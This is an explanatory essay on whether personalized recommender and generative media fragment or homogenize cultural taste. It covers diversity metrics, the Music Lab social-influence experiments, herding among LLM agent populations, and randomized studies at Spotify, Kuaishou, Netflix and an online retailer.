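# Will personalized generative media fragment or homogenize human cultural preferences?

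## What would it mean for culture to fragment or to homogenize?

Personalized generative media are songs, text, images, video or games that an AI model makes for one person, using data about that person. Some people expect that if such media become common, shared culture will shrink, because no two people will hear the same songs or read the same stories. Others expect everyone's taste to move towards what a handful of companies' models produce.

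The debate over whether personalization fragments culture is older than generative media. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) traces it to 1995, when Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, coined "The Daily Me" for a newspaper that software would put together for a single reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the activist Eli Pariser later warned that personalization would leave people with little in common, and Pariser's name for the result, the filter bubble, became common. Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson described the alternatives as a unified "global village" or a fragmented "cyber-Balkans." In their economic model, easier search and communication could lead to either, depending on how much people want to specialize.

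Those writers had in mind software that picks among existing works. Software that makes the works raises the same worry in a form that is harder to define. Fragmentation means that people have less in common, either in the works they know or in the features they like. Homogenization means that people differ less from one another, or that there is less variety overall. These definitions allow both to happen at once.

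### From one broadcast to one listener

Media differ in how much they vary from person to person. A broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone. A recommender system is software that chooses which existing works to show each user, usually from records of past behaviour. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional kind as giving every work in a catalogue a score for the user and displaying the top few. Spotify's DJ feature is one example. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative economy, points out that the feature personalizes the selection, while the songs are the same ones everybody else can play. The next step is a catalogue that fills up with AI-made works, where two users can still come across the same song. At the far end, a model makes the work for one person, and nobody else encounters it unless that person shares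 it.

Hou and colleagues think the line between selecting and creating is blurring, and a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, supports their view. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system makes video advertisements on a platform with over 400 million daily users. One model uses a user's profile and viewing history to predict a string of codes for what the user will want next. Some codes stand for content (topics, products) and others for creative style (rhythm, atmosphere). A second model turns the codes into a shot-by-shot script, and AI agents then produce the pictures, sound and effects. In a live test, the full system earned 1.87% more ad revenue than a strong recommender that could only choose among existing videos.

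But making a video takes far longer than predicting an interest, so the system stores finished videos by content code and reuses them. If a user's predicted code has no video yet, the system shows one from the nearest code that does and adds the missing one to a queue. The codes have four layers with 8,192 entries each, which allows more than four quadrillion combinations, easily enough to give each viewer a private one. Because the system reuses videos, however, what the viewer gets is partly a video for people of their type. According to *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that run on large language models, systems that adapt writing to its readers also tend to work at the level of groups or segments. What companies sell as "made for one person" is therefore personalized to varying degrees, and much of it is not fully individual.

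A provider, meaning a company whose model generates media for many people, can tailor what the model generates in several ways. *GRAVITY* (2025), a paper on personalized text, lists prompting, user profiles and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Prompting is the simplest. A parent can ask for a bedtime story about a lost tractor without any change to the model. Stored memory automates some of this by keeping a profile or notes from earlier sessions and adding them to each new request. Personalization based on behaviour history doesn't require the user to write anything. Kuaishou, for example, bases its predictions on what people watched, clicked and bought.

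Training on feedback changes the model. Kuaishou's system is trained mainly to elicit user reactions such as clicks, likes and purchases, with minimum standards for video quality and for fit with the predicted interest. Because real reactions are sparse, estimates from the company's ranking models fill the gaps. Training on reactions creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the human behaviour it later learns from. It also pools many people's reactions into a shared model, so it may make outputs more similar even while prompts and memories make them more varied.

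### Consuming, making and liking

Claims about culture can easily conflate what people consume, what they make and what they like. A novelist who drafts with a language model may write more like other novelists while reading as widely as ever. Two people with the same taste may never hear the same song if each listens only to music generated for them. People with quite different tastes may still see the same film because everyone is talking about it. Pattie Maes, who built one of the first recommender systems, considered this a large part of why people watch things.

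Hosanagar and colleagues define fragmentation as falling overlap in the items people consume. They leave preferences out of the definition because overlap can change when tastes change or merely when people find out about different products. They also distinguish the product-mix effect, in which overlap grows because people choose a more similar mix, from the volume effect, in which it grows because people consume more. The volume effect can be large. Suppose two people pick songs at random from a catalogue of a thousand. If they go from ten picks each to a hundred, the average number of songs they have in common rises from 0.1 to ten, even though their tastes haven't changed.

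Of the three, liking is the hardest to observe, because what people choose depends on what they are offered. If a recommender stops showing jazz, even people who love jazz will play it less. A test of taste has to hold the options fixed, for instance by having the same people rate the same songs before and after a change in the media they consume. Most platform data record what people consume while the options keep changing, and most experiments on AI writing examine what people make, so neither can establish what people like without further argument.

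### Breadth, difference, variety and concentration

Within-person breadth is how varied one person's own choices are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the person's choices that falls in a given category and the sum runs over all the categories. The unit is the bit. Someone who plays only one genre has an entropy of 0, an even split between two genres gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2. A listener with 90% of plays in one genre and 10% in another comes out at about 0.47. Raising 2 to the power of H turns the figure into an effective number of genres, about 1.4 for that listener. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of the subject, recommends this exponential form over raw entropy as a measure of diversity, and it is certainly easier to picture.

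Pool variety is the variety of all the works made or consumed, taken together. It equals the entropy of the average of everyone's shares.

Between-person difference is how far one person's choices lie from other people's. One good measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) gives the version for two people, with shares P and Q, as

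D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

The distance between two people is the entropy of their averaged genre shares minus the average of their separate entropies. Two people with identical shares score 0, and two with no genre in common score 1 bit. If one listener plays only genre A and the other splits evenly between A and B, their averaged shares are three quarters A and one quarter B, with an entropy of about 0.81. The average of their separate entropies is 0.5, so the distance is about 0.31.

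The measure extends to any number of people. In the general form in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008), the divergence of a group is the entropy of the pool minus the average entropy of its members. Rearranged, that gives

pool variety = average within-person breadth + between-person difference.

Ecologists have long had names for the same three things: alpha for the average diversity within sites, beta for the variation between sites and gamma for the diversity of the whole region. For culture, the equation means that each person's choices can broaden while the whole pool becomes less diverse, provided the differences between people shrink faster than individual choices broaden.

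Concentration, a separate matter, is how much of the attention goes to a few works. Researchers often measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every work gets equal attention and close to 1 when one work in a large catalogue gets nearly all of it. A catalogue of a thousand nearly identical songs with equal plays has no concentration but almost no variety in style.

A study's choice among these quantities can predetermine its answer. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulate a world in which each item's genre is a number on a line. They define the filter bubble effect as the variance of users' average genres (between-person variety) divided by the average variance of each user's own choices (within-person variety), and homogenization as the inverse of the overall spread. Homogenization therefore depends on total variety, and the filter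 bubble effect depends on how that variety divides between and within people.

Two earlier studies had reported a trade-off in which recommenders reduced filter bubbles but made users more alike. According to Anwar and colleagues' reconstruction, those studies in effect measured the filter bubble as the inverse of within-person breadth, and homogeneity as within-person breadth divided by between-person difference. If each person's choices broaden while the differences between people stay the same, the filter-bubble measure falls and the homogeneity measure rises by arithmetic alone. The trade-off may be real in some settings, but those measures would show it whether or not it was.

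### Four listeners, four genres

If four listeners each play a different genre, A, B, C or D, and a recommender then moves all of them to an even split between A and B, each listener hears a wider range of music, but C and D lose their entire audience. The entropy of each listener's plays rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the entropy of everyone's plays combined falls from 2 bits to 1. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a paper by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues on a randomized trial of podcast recommendations on Spotify, uses this example, with four works instead of genres, to show how individual consumption can become less concentrated while total consumption becomes more concentrated.

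Now suppose the four start by dividing their time evenly among all the genres, and then each settles on one, again with no two the same. Personal entropy falls from 2 to 0. Pooled entropy stays at 2, so a record label that looked only at total sales by genre would see no change, even though the four people's genre choices, once identical, no longer overlap.

Personalized generation adds a third case. Each of the four listeners hears a song generated only for them, and all four songs are in genre A. The listeners are as different as possible when compared by song, but identical when compared by genre.

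| Case | Average personal entropy | Between-person difference | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One genre each (A, B, C, D) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone splits A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone plays all four genres | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Private songs, all in A, counted by song | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Private songs, all in A, counted by genre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All figures are in bits, and in every row the first two columns add up to the third.)

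Whether culture is fragmenting or homogenizing can't be answered without specifying a measure and a baseline. People can stop sharing any works even as the works they choose come to have all the same features. Suppose the four listeners each end up with a different private song in genre A. If they all used to play the same hit, also in genre A, the distance between them rises from 0 to 2 when counted by song and stays at 0 when counted by genre, which looks like fragmentation. If each used to play a different song in a different genre, the distance by song stays at 2 while the distance by genre falls from 2 to 0, which looks like homogenization.

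This causes trouble for measures designed for recommender systems. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), a paper on diversity in news, defines a Fragmentation score that compares the ranked lists of every pair of users and averages one minus their overlap, so that 0 means identical lists and 1 means nothing in common. If every song has a single listener, a score of this kind computed over songs will be 1, however similar the songs sound. The news score partly avoids this problem because its unit is a chain of articles on the same event, so two readers with different reports of one flood still count as sharing something. Music and fiction would need an equivalent unit, perhaps a character or a tune, and it isn't obvious what the right one is.

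*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 37,561 readers who used The Washington Post's search tool. Some saw only the ordinary results, and others also saw an AI-written answer, with citations, above them. Readers who got the answers took in 69% more information on the most widely read topics. The effective number of topics also rose, from 4.58 to 5.55 per reader and from 44.4 to 46.4 for the whole audience. Common ground and breadth grew together, which would be impossible if fragmentation and homogenization were opposite ends of one scale.

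Some of the extra common ground arose because readers with AI answers took in 82% more information overall. But individual readers still broadened after Lee and colleagues equalized the amounts, and pairs of readers also became more similar in the topics they consumed. The result again depends partly on what is counted. Lee and colleagues counted topics, and inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited. If they had counted shared texts instead, two readers who asked the tool different questions would have had nothing in common, because they would have read different answers.

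### When the measure follows something else

Genres are easy to count because they are labeled, but most text has no such labels, so researchers use embeddings. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, which gives the text a position in a space where texts with similar meanings should be close together. Treated as vectors, two of these lists have a cosine of 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average cosine over all pairs of texts has become a standard measure of sameness in research on AI and writing.

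It can also be a measure of how long the texts are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, set out to re-examine a result of Liu's own, that conservative commenters on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT appeared while liberal ones had moved far less. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10 words, and then lengthened the excerpt in steps up to 150. The authors and the comments were the same at every step. The average cosine nevertheless climbed from 0.904 to 0.968, eight times the size of the break that Liu had originally reported. (Those figures come from DeBERTa, a language model whose training did not include judging whether sentences are similar.)

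Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month, so that only the lengths of the original comments were preserved. The placebo data still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two camps. Most of the difference seems to have arisen because conservative comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments look more diverse on this measure, so the end of the decline looked like a turn towards sameness. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, longer texts produced the same false turn. After ChatGPT's release, answers grew from 103 to 109 words on one technical site and from 95 to 110 on another. The raw measure showed sharp homogenization, but the placebo fully accounted for it.

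Using a better network helps only sometimes. Liu and Shu tried two whose training included sentence similarity. One was nearly unaffected by length, but the other's scores rose from 0.452 to 0.612 over the same steps. Comparing texts only with others of similar length worked better, and with that correction the difference between the camps was no longer distinguishable from zero under any of the three networks. A popular alternative, subtracting the average embedding and rescaling what remains, can make the measurement worse. Liu and Shu tried it on stories from a randomized experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which people wrote with or without an idea from an AI model. On the raw embeddings, writers who had the AI idea produced more similar stories under all three networks, but the effect changed sign after the subtraction and rescaling.

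This problem therefore does not much affect randomized experiments, but it seriously weakens evidence about trends over time. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that use embedding similarity in this way, 12 of which follow texts over time. They could not confirm that any of those 12 adjusts its similarity scores for length.

Like length, a shared topic can be a confounder, because people sound more alike when they are talking about the same thing. Liu and Shu examined 30 American political events and found that comments across the forums became markedly more similar in the week of the event and the week after, but that the effect had gone by the sixth week. The shared topic accounted for the increase, and comments within a single thread grew no more alike. Researchers who compare the years before and after ChatGPT may therefore mistake the effect of a busy news cycle for a convergence in style.

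The same works can converge on one measure and not on another. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. The code grew more alike on the surface, in variable names and routine steps such as loading data. In one extreme example, about 92% of the submissions that set a starting number for their random-number generators used 42 by May 2026, although the choice is arbitrary. Burtch found no comparable convergence in how contestants approached the problem. That second result deserves some caution because it comes from embeddings compared over time, and Burtch's study is one of the twelve on Liu and Shu's list.

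Whether a difference matters depends on what the work is for. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people whether the responses in 105 AI-generated pairs were meaningfully different. Measures of shared vocabulary correlated with these judgements at 0.67, and embeddings at 0.81. AI judges reached 0.93 once Jain and colleagues had told them what kind of difference counts for the task, such as a new plot or setting in a story, or a new method in a practical problem. The study is small, and the human judges didn't always agree with one another. They agreed 90% of the time overall but 74% of the time on creative writing, the lowest figure for any kind of task they rated.

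## What happens to popularity when people can see what others choose?

Hit songs, books and films sell many times more than the average release, yet the companies that finance them are bad at predicting which releases will become hits. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. One explanation is that people copy one another, so a work gains an audience partly because it already has one. If hits were just much better than everything else, experts ought to be able to spot them. A work generated for one person would not appear on a shared chart, and if charts help to produce hits, a culture without charts should have fewer hits.

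Ordinary sales data can't show how much copying affects popularity, because they record only one of the ways a market could have turned out. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market many times to compare the outcomes.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Salganik and colleagues built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They drew the bands at random from a music-hosting site and screened out any with a following. A college radio DJ and a music editor who saw the list recognized none of the bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers. Visitors picked a song from a menu of bands and titles, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could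 then download it for free.

The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth of them, about 1,400 people, entered an independent condition, where the menu showed only names. The rest entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero, and nobody could see another world's counts.

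Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice with different menus. The grid experiment showed the songs in a random order for each visitor. The ranked experiment showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. (Independent visitors to the ranked experiment got the same column in random order.)

A song's success was its market share, m, meaning its fraction of all the downloads in its world. Inequality was the Gini coefficient, which for S songs comes to

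G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S.

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by taking the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaging it over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averaging over the 48 songs. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another has a difference of four percentage points for that pair. The independent condition had only one world, so the researchers split its members into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

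Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the main figures:

| | Grid, random order | Column, ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of playing the most popular song, counts shown | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity, counts shown | about 7% | about 5% |
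| Gini, no counts shown | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, counts shown (range over eight worlds) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Popularity was more unequal in all sixteen worlds with visible counts than in the independent group in the same experiment, and every ranked world was more unequal than every grid world. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. Salganik and colleagues used a song's market share in the independent condition as a measure of its appeal, and found that the best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but almost any level of success was possible for the rest. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with ranking than with the grid. That increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06), but the difference between visible and hidden counts was clear in both experiments.

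Part of the ranking effect probably came from a song's position in the list rather than from copying. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the data and found that people strongly favoured songs near the top of the column even when the order was random and there were no counts. A chart therefore gives its leaders extra plays from people who start at the top but don't care what is popular.

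### How a small lead grows

Sociologists call the underlying process cumulative advantage. Success attracts more success, so small early differences can become large. Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to pick either song. If they pick A, it leads 2 to 1, and the next listener picks A with probability 2/3. If that listener also picks A, it leads 3 to 1, and the probability rises to 3/4.

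After 100 listeners, every possible split of their choices is equally likely, so there is a 42% chance that one of the songs has at least 80 of the 100 choices. If the listeners had tossed coins instead, the chance would be about one in a billion. Each song wins in about half of these lopsided outcomes. The process therefore makes popularity both unequal and unpredictable, even though A and B are equally good.

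Real listeners also have their own tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and half of all listeners follow their taste while the other half copy in proportion to past downloads. If B reaches a 70% share by luck, the next listener picks it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, so B's share falls, and in the long run A's share settles at 60%. If the copiers instead all take whatever is at the top of the chart, and B is on top, B gets every copier and 40% of the other listeners. That is 70% of new downloads, so B will almost certainly stay on top.

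So copying can preserve an accident or only delay its correction. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how the correction can happen when enough people resist the crowd and choose the better option, giving others a reason to do the same. Hashemi and colleagues looked for this in Music Lab by dividing each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The rank correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid worlds and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the ranked worlds. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

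The early visitors mattered much more when the site ranked the songs. In the grid worlds, the first 30 people's choices had a correlation of only 0.32 with everyone else's later choices, while the correlation between popularity and appeal was 0.74. In the ranked worlds, the first correlation was 0.72 and the second was 0.56. This is roughly what we would expect from the chart example, although the sessions ended too soon to show whether popularity in the ranked worlds would eventually have matched appeal as closely as it did in the grid worlds.

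### False charts and a different audience

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether a false popularity ranking can become true. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, they reversed the real popularity ranking of a set of songs. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a similar experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who gave random first votes to comments on a live website much like Reddit. The experiment involved more than 100,000 comments. A random upvote made further upvotes more likely, while a random downvote attracted more votes of both kinds but had no lasting negative effect on average.

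The 2009 study by Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked experiment with 2,930 people and the same 48 songs to test whether the results depended on using American teenagers. The new participants were older and more international, had noticeably different tastes, and listened to about twice as many songs each. Visible counts again made success less predictable and increased inequality to about the same level as among the teenagers. Different songs became hits, though. "Life's Mystery," an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

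The songs' popularity was more predictable than it was among the teenagers. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because people who sample more songs are less likely to miss the good ones. It may also have been chance, since there were only two worlds to compare.

They also asked what would help a record executive forecast each song's market share. Knowing what the independent group had chosen reduced the forecasting error by 38% for the 2009 worlds and 16% for the teenage worlds, compared with assuming that all the songs would do equally well. Knowing which songs had become hits with the other audience made almost no difference (a 2% reduction in error for one audience and a 3% increase for the other), so a hit in one market was poor evidence of what people in another would like.

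Visible counts may not have changed anyone's opinion of a song. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) modelled the original data as two decisions, whether to play a song and whether to download it after hearing it. They found that social influence affected only the decision to play. The 2009 figures are less consistent with this finding, since people who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they played, compared with 14% for people who didn't. The counts may have influenced their decisions to download, or may have led them to better songs.

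How arbitrary the hits are also depends on how the site ranks songs. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) simulated a 50-song market modelled on Music Lab. When the site ordered songs to maximize expected downloads, using estimates of each song's quality as well as its past popularity, the same song got the most downloads nearly every time. Inequality was even higher than when songs were ranked by downloads. In a harder version, where the songs with the most attractive names were the worst to listen to, a good deal of unpredictability returned. A later experiment by the same group, *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, likewise found that social influence does not inherently make markets unpredictable. A platform with a good estimate of what people will enjoy can therefore have enormous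 hits that are not arbitrary.

### When the audience also makes the works

The songs in Music Lab never changed. With generated media, any listener could become a producer, and popular works can shape what people make next. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,008 people that comes closer to that situation, although people made all the changes by hand.

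Gautheron and colleagues set up 128 separate markets, each starting from one small black-and-white image. At each of 60 steps, one participant saw up to 12 of the latest images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market. Participants were told to make something that later participants would choose. In half of the markets, they could also see how many times others had built on each image.

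Gautheron and colleagues found that visible popularity made the images in a market less varied in their pixels, meanings and lines of descent. It also made success more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69. Both figures are high compared with Music Lab's, but each image was shown for only 12 turns and chosen about once on average, so random choice alone would give a coefficient of about 0.5.

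People who saw the counts also edited more cautiously. Their odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and their odds of extending an existing pattern were 18% higher. For most of the experiment, other people rated their images as less creative and less attractive. Towards the end, the gap closed and may have reversed, possibly because smaller edits do less damage to an image that is already good.

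### Taking away the chart

These results suggest that personalized generation would lead to fewer and smaller hits. People who couldn't see one another's choices spread their downloads more evenly and, in the image markets, made more varied work. If each person gets different works, there are no shared download counts to copy, so everyone would be in something like the independent condition.

The comparison is loose because Music Lab's independent visitors all chose from the same 48 songs, whereas a song with one listener can't become a hit however much people copy each other. For private works, the forecast can only apply to features such as genres, themes and voices. In Music Lab, visible counts drew people in the same world towards the same songs. They also made the worlds differ from one another, because different songs got ahead by chance in each, while random halves of the independent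 group made much the same choices. Without charts, members of any one group might therefore differ more in the kinds of music they play, while two groups with similar tastes might become more alike.

Music Lab is also limited evidence about taste. At least half of the visitors played no more than one song and downloaded nothing. Each person took part once, without friends, critics or advertising, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets. The experiment did not track whether hearing a popular song changed what participants liked a month later. Experiments on streaming services are closer to everyday listening, but they rarely include parallel histories to compare.

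Charts could also return if people post the songs that a model made for them and others can play those songs and see the play counts. This would recreate the conditions of Music Lab. Sharing wouldn't have to mean passing on the same file. In Gautheron and colleagues' markets, everyone contributed a new image, and a count of how often others had built on each one was enough to narrow the results. The same might well happen with prompts, characters and melodies that people can adapt.

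More seriously, a system can pass on other people's choices without displaying them. Numbers such as downloads are often inputs to later recommendations, as *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* points out. A generator trained on clicks and purchases, like Kuaishou's, can similarly reproduce features of what people chose. Suppose early viewers happen to click on videos with fast cuts. Training then makes fast cuts more common in what later viewers see, and the extra exposure leads to more clicks on them. Retraining would thus give a style the kind of cumulative advantage that a visible download count can give a song.

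Hidden influence of this kind might be harder to resist than a chart, because viewers can't discount a popularity signal they don't know about, whereas visitors to Music Lab could see a count and ignore it. If Krumme and colleagues are right that copying works through what people sample, the generator also affects the step that matters most, because its users sample whatever it produces. Each provider's audience might then resemble one Music Lab world, favoring whichever features became popular early. Detailed data about each user would weaken the effect, since the system would need to rely less on what other people liked.

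No Music Lab experiment tests that possibility, but two multiple-world experiments from 2026, with AI agents as the audience, bear on part of it. Hashemi and colleagues used the AI music generator Suno to produce 48 new songs rather than reuse the original ones, partly because language models might have learned in training how popular those were. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It chose four songs by title, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. The researchers tested thirteen language models, and each population consisted of copies of one model.

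Without counts, the average Gini coefficient was already 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people in the ranked Music Lab experiment. Showing the counts raised it to 0.71, and ranking the songs raised it to 0.79. The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics while people listened to music, and Hashemi and colleagues say it needs a matched human study. The experiment also doesn't show that popularity data in training caused the initial agreement, since copies of one model share all their training and any part of it could make their choices similar.

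In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) found the same pattern with economics papers instead of songs. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read 114 abstracts and chose which papers to read in full. The Gini coefficient for selections was 0.84 when the agents could see earlier choices and 0.75 when they couldn't. Agents who couldn't see earlier choices picked about 17 papers each. If they had all picked the same 17, the coefficient would have been 0.85, so they were close to unanimous even without seeing the counts. In a follow-up, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers a head start of five invented selections, which raised the rate at which agents chose them from 14% to 60%.

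## Have personalized recommendations narrowed listeners or driven them apart?

Music Lab's charts showed everyone in a world the same counts. A personalized recommender shows each user a different list, which should weaken the advantage of items that are already popular. But most recommenders build those lists from other people's choices, so the advantage may survive. Several platforms have run large experiments on this, and the results seem at first to conflict. Individual podcast listeners chose a narrower range and became less like one another, while individual shoppers chose a wider range but converged on the same products.

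### Ten podcasts, chosen two ways

The podcast trial by Holtz and colleagues ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. It covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the ten podcasts on the shelf based on their music listening and demographic data. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of their gender, age group and country. The lists stayed fixed throughout the trial, and the shelf disappeared once a user played or followed any podcast.

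Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, entirely because more people listened. The share who played at least one podcast rose from 4.8% to about 6.5%, while people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

With personalization, each listener's podcast plays became less varied on average. Their entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.51% lower (about 0.79 bits instead of 0.89). Personalization also changed who listened, which could skew this comparison, so Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way and found a fall of 11.29%. They had only age, gender and account age to identify those people, but the two figures are close.

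Holtz and colleagues found that differences between listeners increased. They measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average for that listener's group, and this score rose 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753.

Both effects were measured from very little listening per person. Listeners in the comparison group played about 1.6 podcasts each in the two weeks. A podcast with four category labels counts as a quarter of a play in each, so playing it once scores 2 bits of breadth, while playing two different podcasts labeled only as comedy scores 0. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in breadth came from podcasts with fewer labels. The fall in breadth also partly explains the rise in difference, since someone who plays only one category will usually be further from the average than someone who plays three. Their count of individual podcasts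 is better evidence that the audience spread out, with the Gini coefficient among the 1,000 most played falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

Some of the effect spilled over to parts of the app that the trial did not change, such as search and the user's own library. Streams from those parts rose by 10.47%, and their entropy fell by 3.31%. The difference between listeners grew by 14.04% on the home screen but did not detectably change elsewhere. The spillover may not mean that people went looking for different things, since it would include someone who discovered a podcast on the shelf and later played another episode from their library.

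After the two-week trial, the effects shrank quickly and in some cases vanished. Spotify briefly removed the shelf, then in late May launched the personalized version for everyone in a less prominent position. The personalized suggestions changed what people played while the suggestions were displayed, but there was little sign of a lasting change in habits.

### Broader shoppers, more bestsellers

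Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied the music listening of more than 100 million subscribers over 28 days in July 2019. They placed every song in a 40-dimensional space, based on which songs people put together in playlists, and scored each listener by how tightly their songs clustered. For the vast majority of listeners, the songs they picked themselves were more varied than those from algorithmic playlists, editors' playlists and radio. Users whose listening broadened over a year had generally shifted away from those sources and towards their own collections.

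This fits the podcast result, but it doesn't show that algorithms narrow people's tastes. Anderson and colleagues point out that listeners may use recommendations when they want more of the same and explore on their own when they want something new. For example, a radio station that starts from a Beatles song is supposed to play similar songs.

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found a different result in a randomized trial of online shopping at a large North American retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some shoppers saw no recommendations, while others saw suggestions based on what buyers or viewers of the same product had also bought or viewed. In a wide range of product categories, recommendations made total sales more concentrated, but the variety of an individual's purchases didn't necessarily fall and could even rise.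 Shoppers explored new kinds of products, but similar shoppers explored the same ones.

Niche products sold more units with recommendations but still lost market share. For example, if a niche product goes from 10 sales to 12 while a bestseller goes from 1,000 to 1,500, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 0.99% to 0.79%. A small producer might therefore welcome the recommender even as hits take a larger share of the market.

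### What the recommendations replaced

Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in measurement, algorithm and setting. Measurement does not fully explain it. Holtz and colleagues counted categories, while Lee and Hosanagar counted products, but the fall in the podcast Gini coefficient shows that the studies disagree about concentration even when both count individual items. The difference in units might explain part of the disagreement over the breadth of each person's choices, because a person can buy many new products in one category. However, Lee and Hosanagar found that shoppers also moved into new categories.

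The comparison group probably matters more. Spotify compared personalized lists with what was in effect a separate popularity chart for each demographic group, while the retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations. Suppose four people each play a different genre when nothing is recommended to them. A common chart moves all four to genre A. A crude form of personalization sorts them into two types and gives one pair A and the other pair B. The difference between them is 2 bits with no recommendations, 0 with the chart and 1 with personalization. The same recommender therefore leaves people less alike than the chart would, but more alike than they would be without recommendations.

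Recent work at Netflix supports this reading. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewers' choices to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. The model predicts that replacing the current recommender with a popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12% and make consumption much less diverse. Returning to the kind of personalized algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce engagement by 4% and also lower diversity. Neither change was tested directly, but the model's predictions of substitution between types of title matched the results of a randomized experiment fairly well.

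*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment to measure the effect of smaller improvements. It followed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released during that period. The updates shifted recommendations and plays from the top 5% of titles to those between the 50th and 95th percentiles, but the bottom half barely gained.

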